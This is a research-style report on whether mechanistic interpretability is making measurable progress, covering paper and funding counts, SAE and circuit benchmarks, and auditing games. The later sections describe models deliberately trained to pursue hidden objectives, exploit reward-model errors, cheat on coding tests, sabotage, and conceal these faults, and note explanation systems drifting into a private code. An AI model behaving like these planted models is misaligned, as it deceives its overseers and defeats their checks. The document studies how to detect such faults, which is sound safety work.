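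Workshops are another sign of interest. They are one- or two-day meetings attached to a large conference, and they often accept early work. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at the ICML conference in 2024. The second, at NeurIPS in December 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third.

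One attendance figure can't show growth, and submission counts would be hard to compare from year to year. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), the organisers announced an "Expanded Scope" for the second workshop and welcomed any work that helps people understand models. In their call for the third, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, they invite papers that the main conference has already accepted, so adding workshop papers to conference papers will count some of them twice.

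The workshop keeps getting a place, which is some evidence of interest in the subject. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44, so the selection committee evidently thought that enough people cared about the subject. Demand for a meeting doesn't show that the field is progressing, though, because a subject can attract people when its main problems are still unsolved.

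The supply of new researchers also depends on decisions that forecasters can't predict from a growth curve. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, supported about 80 fellows in winter 2025. It deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research in that group in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. The number of papers kept rising that year, but a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in trainees would have missed this change.

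### Grants and investment

Funding is the hardest input to measure. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $763.6 million in individual AI safety grants up to mid-2026 and classifies only $1.04 million of that as interpretability funding. Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, received $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field average.

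This doesn't show 37 times better value, because the $1.04 million in listed grants is only part of the spending. Divided among the 17 people on Anthropic's team, it would have given each a single payment of about $61,000. Companies pay for much of the research out of their own budgets, which don't appear in any list of grants. Some grants also cover several kinds of safety research, and the project leaves these unclassified. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) put grants for mechanistic interpretability from charities in the effective altruism movement in the millions, so the list is probably incomplete even for philanthropy.

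The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million in a single round of private investment, 48 times the value of all the grants that the project attributes to interpretability. The project rightly counts investments and grants separately. Investors expect a return, and a company may earn it by selling tools that improve products but have little to do with finding dangerous faults. Adding the two together would also make funding appear to jump almost fiftyfold because of one deal.

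### Releases of open tools

Shared tools are closer to an output than papers are, since other people can use them directly. Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a large model takes more computing power than many university groups can afford. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of ready-made SAEs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released SAEs for every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. A participant in the summer 2024 MATS programme later co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

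A count of releases would give Gemma Scope the same weight as a script a student wrote in a weekend. Downloads are a better measure of interest, but the total combines engineers examining a model before its release with students doing homework and automated systems that fetch the same file every night. To show that a tool is maturing, a count would have to record something like how many developers used it on a new model and how often the result changed what they did. Few companies have a reason to publish that, especially when the tool found nothing.

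### When would more effort mean better tools?

Paper counts can predict the number of working tools only if the proportion of useful papers stays roughly constant. Suppose that 4% of the 257 arXiv papers from 2024 presented a tool that beat the baseline on a practical job, and that 2% of the 657 from 2025 did. These invented percentages would give about 10 useful papers in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The number of useful papers would have grown by less than a third, while the total number of papers grew to more than two and a half times its 2024 level.

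*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, which a newcomer to the field assembled by following citations from about 350 starting papers. The newcomer's impression is that most of the papers are not substantive, because academics gain more from publishing something novel than from reducing the risk from AI. This is one person's judgement, and it covers all of AI safety, not just interpretability, but it fits with Stephen Casper's complaint that far too much interpretability work stops at an untested interpretation.

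Researchers also need to build on each other's results, and a large number of papers makes that harder. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS grew from fewer than 100 accepted papers in 1987 to about 4,500 in 2024. It argues that papers are becoming harder to find, relate to other work and replicate, because the vocabulary that connects them keeps changing. Interpretability is probably worse off than most topics, because "mechanistic" has four meanings in use. Two groups may unknowingly run the same experiment, in which case counting their papers would double the apparent progress.

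The effort must also go to methods that turn out to work. After Anthropic published promising results with SAEs in 2023, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven pieces of follow-up work from 2024 alone. This work raised the paper count, but much of what researchers, including Google DeepMind's team, learned from it was that SAEs were less useful than people had hoped. A forecaster who took the rising count as a sign that reliable tools were getting closer would have been misled.

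Even a perfect count of useful effort would not show how much harder each advance is than the last, and any model that turns effort into progress has to make an assumption about this. The best way to find out would be to compare the inputs with an outcome, such as the share of planted faults that investigators find, over many years. The arXiv series for interpretability starts in 2020, so it covers only six complete years, and more than half of its papers date from the last of those years.

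## Do benchmark scores show the tools improving?

Benchmark scores measure outcomes more directly than paper counts do, because each score shows how well a tool did on a particular test. But the scores that have risen most steadily measure things far removed from practical use, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation. Gains on practical tasks are smaller, and simpler methods often do better.

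### Larger models and longer lists of features

The easiest numbers to collect are the size of the models studied and the number of features extracted. Wang and colleagues found their 2022 circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a common choice for circuit research in 2025, has nearly 70 times as many. Moving to larger models took engineering work, since a method that needs one experiment per connection is too slow for a large network. But running a tool on a large model doesn't mean that the tool's output is correct or useful.

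The number of features is an even weaker indicator, because researchers choose it before they train an SAE. Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection includes SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes from SAEs of all three sizes and found that size made relatively little difference to how well the probes worked.

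A count also includes features with misleading labels. One feature in the same study had the label "mentions of living rooms", and it picked out English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly. It didn't respond to the French translation, so it was tracking the English wording rather than the concept.

### Reconstruction can improve while fault detection stands still

Researchers commonly score an SAE's reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained:

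fraction of variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. The notation ‖ ‖² means squaring the difference at each position and adding up the squares. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0. Using more features at once makes reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison holds the average number of active features constant.

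Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations more accurately than older ones with the same number of active features. A language model also predicts text better when it runs on the newer reconstructions.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any gain for safety. Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the topic, the second is 5 or −5 depending on the language, and the third is 1 if the model is lying and −1 if it is honest. All eight combinations are equally common, so the average activation is (0, 0, 0), and every activation's squared distance from that average is 10² + 5² + 1² = 126. Suppose also that a research team releases a better SAE each year.

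| Year | Reconstruction of (10, 5, 1) | Squared gap | Fraction of variance explained | Accuracy at telling lies from honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 0) | 26 | 0.79 | 50% |
| 2 | (10, 2.5, 0) | 7.25 | 0.94 | 50% |
| 3 | (10, 5, 0) | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |

The other seven activations have the same gaps. The unexplained variance falls from 21% to under 1%, but the third number in the reconstruction is always zero, so anyone who relies on the reconstruction has to guess whether the model is lying. A probe on the original activations could get every case right by reading the third number. Squaring the differences gives most weight to the large numbers, so the SAE can lose a small but important signal while barely changing its score.

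### Eight SAE designs on the same test

The SAEBench test suite scores SAEs on practical tasks as well as on reconstruction. One of its tests is based on an experiment that tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge by changing the values of related features. Kantamneni and Engels report that on most of the practical tasks, newer designs do not consistently beat older ones.

Their own study has something close to a time series, because it compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. All the SAEs had about 16,000 features and were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers built probes from 16 features of each SAE and tested them on the same datasets. Probes from the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Fourteen months is a short period, but it was long enough for reconstruction to improve noticeably.

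A newer design can still fix a particular defect without raising its average score. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind credit the latest of the eight, the Matryoshka SAE, with substantial progress on feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "city" feature might stay at zero for Paris because the SAE has a separate "Paris" feature. An auditor who relied on the general feature would miss those cases, so the improvement could matter even if probing scores barely changed.

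### How MIB scores circuits and variables

SAEBench covers only one kind of tool, while *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) compares many. It uses tasks with known answers, such as two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

In the circuit track, a method ranks the parts of a model by their importance to a task. Evaluators keep the top 0.1%, then larger shares up to 50%, and overwrite the rest with activations from a second prompt that has a different answer. They then measure how strongly the model prefers the first prompt's answer to the second's:

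faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing kept) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing kept)

Suppose the full model scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong one, but 5 points below it when evaluators overwrite everything. A circuit that scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one has a faithfulness of (3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.8. A circuit with a 7-point gap has a faithfulness of 1.2, perhaps because it leaves out parts of the model that narrow the gap.

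Researchers summarise the results across circuit sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness were 0.8 at every size, CPR would be 0.8 and CMD would be 0.2. If it were 1.2 instead, CPR would be 1.2 but CMD would still be 0.2. CMD matters more to an auditor, because a circuit that outperforms the model does not accurately describe how the model works.

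In the causal-variable track, a method has to find where a model stores a particular intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition problem. Evaluators run the model on 13 + 25, which involves no carrying, and replace the contents of the proposed location with what it held during 17 + 25, which does. If the location is right, the model should answer 48 instead of 38. The score is the percentage of such swaps that change the answer as predicted.

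EAP-IG-inputs did best overall in the circuit track. It uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to estimate the importance of all the connections at once instead of overwriting them one at a time. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from labelled examples, did best in the causal-variable track. SAE features did no better there than ordinary neurons. For instance, when the variable was a city's continent in Gemma 2, DAS averaged 75%, neurons 66% and SAE features 64%.

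MIB also includes a model that researchers trained to contain a particular circuit, so they can compare the circuit a method finds with the true one. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71 on it, the lowest of five related methods. The best of the five scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44. This result is a reason to doubt that the top scorer on ordinary models is the best at finding the true circuit, though one small artificial model isn't enough to establish which method is best.

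### Is there a series after 2025?

The closest thing to a second measurement is a competition later in 2025 that used MIB's private test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams. The table compares the best original method with the best competition entry on some of the tests. The names task is the one the GPT-2 circuit performs, in which a model has to work out who received a drink.

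| Test | Best original method | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|
| Names task, GPT-2 (CPR, higher is better) | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Names task, Qwen 2.5 (CPR, higher is better) | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Names task, Llama 3.1 (CMD, lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Continent of a city, Llama 3.1 | 75% | 84% |
| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 | 58% | 70% |
| Carry in addition, Llama 3.1 | 54% | 53% |

The teams made clear progress on the task about city facts but none on the arithmetic carry. CMD scores on the names task had almost no room to improve. The entry with the best CPR scores averaged the rankings of four methods, so some of the progress came from combining existing tools.

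Arad and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently flexible method can appear to find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't contain. This is less worrying here because a simpler entry scored about as well as the most flexible one, but they still want more checks.

Researchers continued to report MIB scores in 2026, but on different parts of the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a method called RelP on five tasks in Llama 3.1, where it had the best CMD on three and the second-best on two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) combined two of the benchmark's tasks with new prompts and got results comparable to those of EAP-IG. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared a new method, JunTALearner, with an earlier one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task, and which method did better depended on the metric. JunTALearner's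 values of 1 − CMD add up to 9.1 out of a possible 12, and MAttr's add up to 1.0. But MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance.

These results can't simply be joined into a series. JunTALearner selects whole components, such as attention heads, while EAP-IG-inputs selects individual connections between components, which allows much finer choices. The 2026 comparison also used the public test data instead of the private data. JunTALearner's total implies an average CMD of about 0.24, and EAP-IG-inputs averaged about 0.07 across eleven combinations in the 2025 results, so plotting the two figures together would make circuit discovery appear to have become more than three times worse.

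### Three comparisons with simple baselines

Developers choosing a tool need to know whether it beats the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. In the detection test, a method must recognise texts that contain a concept. The score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

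In the steering test, researchers use a method to make the model include a concept in its answers. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it sharply and a zero makes it zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

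| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means uses the same subtraction that Anthropic's researchers used to find the direction for being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with averages over many texts. It beat SAEs on both tests. Poor feature labels caused much of the SAEs' trouble with detection, since using labelled examples to choose features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting the words in each text did almost as well, and choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

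Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to have an advantage. They reasoned that a probe built from a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead than one that can use every number in an activation. They collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and made the job difficult in four ways:

1. They cut the number of training examples, in some cases to two.
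2. They made one answer much rarer than the other, down to 5% of examples.
3. They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
4. They tested the probes on data unlike the training data, such as translated text.

For the first two conditions, the researchers imitated an engineer choosing from a toolkit. They trained five ordinary kinds of probe, picked the best one on validation data, and tested it on separate data. Then they added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated this. Choosing on validation data prevents a method from getting credit for a lucky test result. With wrong labels or shifted data, validation results are a poor guide, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of the four conditions.

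The researchers nearly reached a more favourable conclusion because they at first let only the SAE probes use the whole of each text. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, or word fragment, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they alone used the whole text, then fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to use it too.

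In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to safety. They tried to detect harmful requests when the test used kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. The data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous prompt. Linear probes were nearly perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

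The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded information about harm, as the SAE in the invented example discarded the sign of a lie. The team reduced its work on SAEs several months before it announced its wider change of strategy.

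The three studies agree, but they aren't fully independent. All three relied mainly on Gemma 2 and SAEs from Gemma Scope, and Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both probing projects. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 with different SAEs. The evidence against using 2024 SAEs for known concepts is therefore strong, but it applies less to later designs.

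### Better labels and unknown concepts

SAE steering results later improved. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels in AxBench had made SAEs look worse than they were. A language model had generated Gemma Scope's existing labels from texts on which each feature responded. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They found the features that best matched each tag, kept the 50 strongest matches, and chose a steering strength for each.

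With these labels, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, though still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a partly unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. They also accept that steering with features damages a model in a controlled way, which makes it less useful in a product. Researchers can still use it to confirm that a feature has the effect its label implies.

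This is a good reason not to treat the original AxBench score as the limit of what SAEs can do. But the improvement isn't like-for-like, because AxBench tested a sample of 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched a tag. A safety team can't choose its concepts that way, because it has to detect deception even if no SAE feature matches it well. The SAEs also came from the same 2024 collection, so the higher score reflects better labelling and selection rather than a better SAE.

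The other reply is that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task, because they cover only known concepts and not the discovery of unknown ones. In one of the 113 datasets, SAE features helped the researchers notice that AI-written texts usually ended with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. A probe could have learned this accidental difference instead of anything about style.

The researchers later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by looking at which words in a large body of text it responded to most. Kantamneni and Engels still think SAEs made the flaw considerably easier to find. They also expect a probe to miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest pattern, since it combines everything into one score. They suggest a benchmark in which people must do a lot of interpretability work in a short time.

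One commenter on their essay argued that even a perfect SAE might lose to ordinary probes in the probing tests, because judging whether one sentence follows from another may depend on hundreds of small clues. An ordinary probe can combine all of them, but the SAE probes could use only 16 or 128 features. Another commenter accepted that the results hardly matter to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery, but thought they meant SAEs were much less useful in practice, and wanted to see practical tasks that good circuit discovery makes possible. Without such tasks, forecasters who accept the discovery argument can explain the low probing scores but have nothing to track instead.

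### Why the scores don't form a series

New benchmarks keep replacing old ones. AxBench appeared in January 2025 and MIB in April, and by November the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) included CE-Bench, another test for SAEs. A new benchmark can't show a trend until somebody runs older tools on it. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for eight SAE designs, so their nearly flat trend is more informative than a comparison of headline scores from different papers.

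Researchers also tune their tools to the score. Training an SAE directly reduces its reconstruction error, so a better score is partly just evidence that the training worked. Smith and colleagues advise researchers to spend much less effort on small gains in reconstruction and more on what stops SAEs from being useful.

Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem with scores for how understandable an SAE's features are. Suppose 99 of an SAE's 100 features have clear meanings but each responds to only one text in 1,000, while the last has no clear meaning and responds to half of all texts. If every feature counts equally, the SAE scores 99%. But the unclear feature produces an average of 0.5 responses per text and the other 99 together produce about 0.1, so more than 80% of the responses have no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues therefore tried weighting each feature by how often it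 responds. Private test data would not prevent this problem, because the scoring rule causes it.

The hardest problem is that nobody has a list of the true features or circuits in a commercial model. Researchers can build a small model with a known circuit, but a tool that works there may fail on a model that learned its own circuits. They can also study an ordinary model and rely on indirect scores, such as faithfulness, but a wrong explanation might score well too. A compromise is to train a known fault into an otherwise ordinary language model, then check the investigators' answer against it.

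## Can the tools find faults planted in a model?

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and investigators try to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check each report and measure how often a tool leads to the correct answer. In an ordinary model, investigators who find nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or their tools missed something.

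Interpretability tools have helped investigators find some planted faults since 2025. But in AuditBench, the broadest of the tests described here, the best results came from tools that don't examine the model's internals. The tests also differ too much to show whether success rates are rising.

### One hidden objective, four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around reward models, which are separate AI models that imitate human judgement to score answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

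The model exploited the other five as well. The only link between the 52 behaviours is that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores. They also trained it never to reveal this objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had to explain its odd behaviour and list the errors it exploited. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data succeeded, and the one that could not failed. Finding the documents about reward models was the key step, because a team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

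On the best-performing team, one researcher used an SAE to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well.

The SAE did better when the starting point was a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for that recipe returns only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and turning them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

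Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Access to the training data mattered a great deal in the game, but it may help auditors less with a natural fault, which may not come from a small set of documents that explains it.

### Agents that can repeat the game

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which are language models that choose and use tools over many steps. Each run starts afresh, so researchers can repeat the game until they have a reliable success rate, then remove a tool and see how much the rate falls.

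Anthropic's agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

More attempts could explain much of that rise. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in four runs (1 − 0.87⁴) and 75% in ten. The outer agent would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The success rate rose from 13% to 42% without any improvement in the tools, so anyone comparing success rates needs to know how many runs each one allowed.

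Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar fault. The researchers found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning.

### Fourteen faults in 56 models

A tool that finds one hidden objective may miss other kinds of fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 different faults in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version of the model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

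The researchers planted each fault in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the fault, using either a weaker method that showed them only good evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. These combinations gave four versions of each fault, or 56 models in total.

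The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The basic version could only chat with the model it was investigating, and twelve other versions each had one extra tool. Every version investigated every model 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the basic agent succeeded about 37% of the time and that the best tools raised this to over 50%. They later found a bug in the data for the stronger concealment training, where an average of 11% of the examples had taught the models to write the user's next message. After retraining the affected models and repeating every experiment, they reported success rates of 35.5% for the basic agent and between 51.6% and 58.0% with the three best tools.

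All three are black-box tools. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, one has it write the user's side of a conversation, and one forces its answer to begin with chosen words. These tools didn't help when the agent used them unaided, but they did when another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Continuing raw text found over 80% of the faults in models trained on documents, probably because it resembled the way those models had learned their faults.

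The five white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped on average only with the easiest group of models.

| How the model learned the fault | Concealment training | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

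The tools varied widely around the average. The best included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The worst was steering the model towards honesty, which cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

The comparison also favours the best black-box tools because the agent could give them hints about what to try next, while SAEs, activation oracles and one other white-box tool returned readings from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A fault that appears only when the user works at Anthropic might barely show up in those readings. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about these particular tools, but weaker evidence about what an investigator could learn from a model's internals.

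### Why a useful signal may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained evidence of the fault. Some tools passed this test but didn't help the agent find more faults. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other agents spent their time on false leads, because models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

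The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known fault is much easier than working out an unknown one. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are a good clue to anyone who already knows the fault. In response, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the fault.

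When an agent does follow up a clue, the gain can be large. Some models argued against AI regulation when asked about specific laws. In one of these models, the basic agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. An agent with SAEs found it in 8 runs and one with activation oracles in 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

A better investigator could close some of this gap with the same tools, so agent success is a poor measure of interpretability alone, though it is a good measure of whether an audit would work.

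### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) make the signal easier to use by describing an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

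loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers scale every activation to length 1. For a hypothetical activation of (0.6, 0.8), a text that leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6) has a loss of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A text that leads it to (1, 0) has a loss of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many passages of text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
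2. The verbalizer explains new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds each one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that give a small loss. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the original activations.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. Without the first stage, some early runs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. A further penalty limits how far the verbalizer can move from its starting point.

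### What NLAs added to an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the reward-model objective from 2025. The 2025 agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. This time, the researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text to test whether an agent could find the objective in the model itself, without first finding the data that caused it.

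Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) sometimes helped agents find a planted fault. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without NLAs succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found text that mentioned known reward-model biases.

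This is the clearest evidence so far that a new interpretability tool can help with an audit, because agents with and without it faced the same task. But at least 85% of the runs with NLAs still failed. NLAs mainly helped the agents work out what the odd behaviours had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without NLAs and gained nothing from them.

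The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, and they read activations from there. The output of NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers, and training an NLA for each would be expensive.

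For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each activation then takes about 500 tokens to explain. Reading a whole 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about 5 million tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts to read.

### False claims in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text that the model was reading. One explanation attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a poem prompt that didn't contain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more reliable. Investigators can check claims like these against the text, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model was planning.

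Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective is at fault. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description could also identify it, just as a library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its contents.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better than that system at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found, in an artificial setting where the true contents were known, that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together came to rely on false wording as a private code.

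Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording. This is good evidence against a code based on odd word choices, but the explanations could still contain false statements that the reconstructor has learned to interpret, because a false statement keeps its meaning when translated.

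Researchers are trying to reduce false claims in these explanations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training signal so that an explanation has to account for a range of possible activations instead of one, which slowed the growth of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage that rewards true statements and penalises false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but the explanations became vague when they applied the reward throughout training.

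Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, NLAs got worse at revealing which historical period a text came from and how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Accusing a sound model

Most auditing games reward investigators for finding the planted fault but don't penalise them for reporting faults that don't exist. In AuditBench, an agent could succeed with nine false reports and one correct one. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model without one. Llama 3.3 may also have undesirable behaviours that nobody planted, and an agent that correctly reported one would get no credit.

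False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a serious hidden fault, and an auditor catches 60% of the faulty models but also flags 20% of the sound ones. The auditor would flag 3 faulty models and 19 sound ones, so a developer who delayed the release of every flagged model would be wrong 19 times out of 22.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two is a very small sample, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both. The three saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.

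### Three success rates that don't make a trend

The headline figures were 13% in July 2025, 37% in March 2026 and 12% to 15% in May 2026. They come from tests that differ in almost every respect, so they are not good evidence that the tools improved and then got worse.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 13% | About 37% | 12–15% |
| Fault | Pleasing reward models | 14 different faults | Pleasing reward models |
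| Model with the fault | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Investigator | Anthropic's 2025 agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Interpretability tools | Yes | None | NLAs |
| Access to training data | Yes | No | No |
| What counted as success | Finding the hidden objective | Any of ten guesses | Finding the root cause, under a revised rubric |

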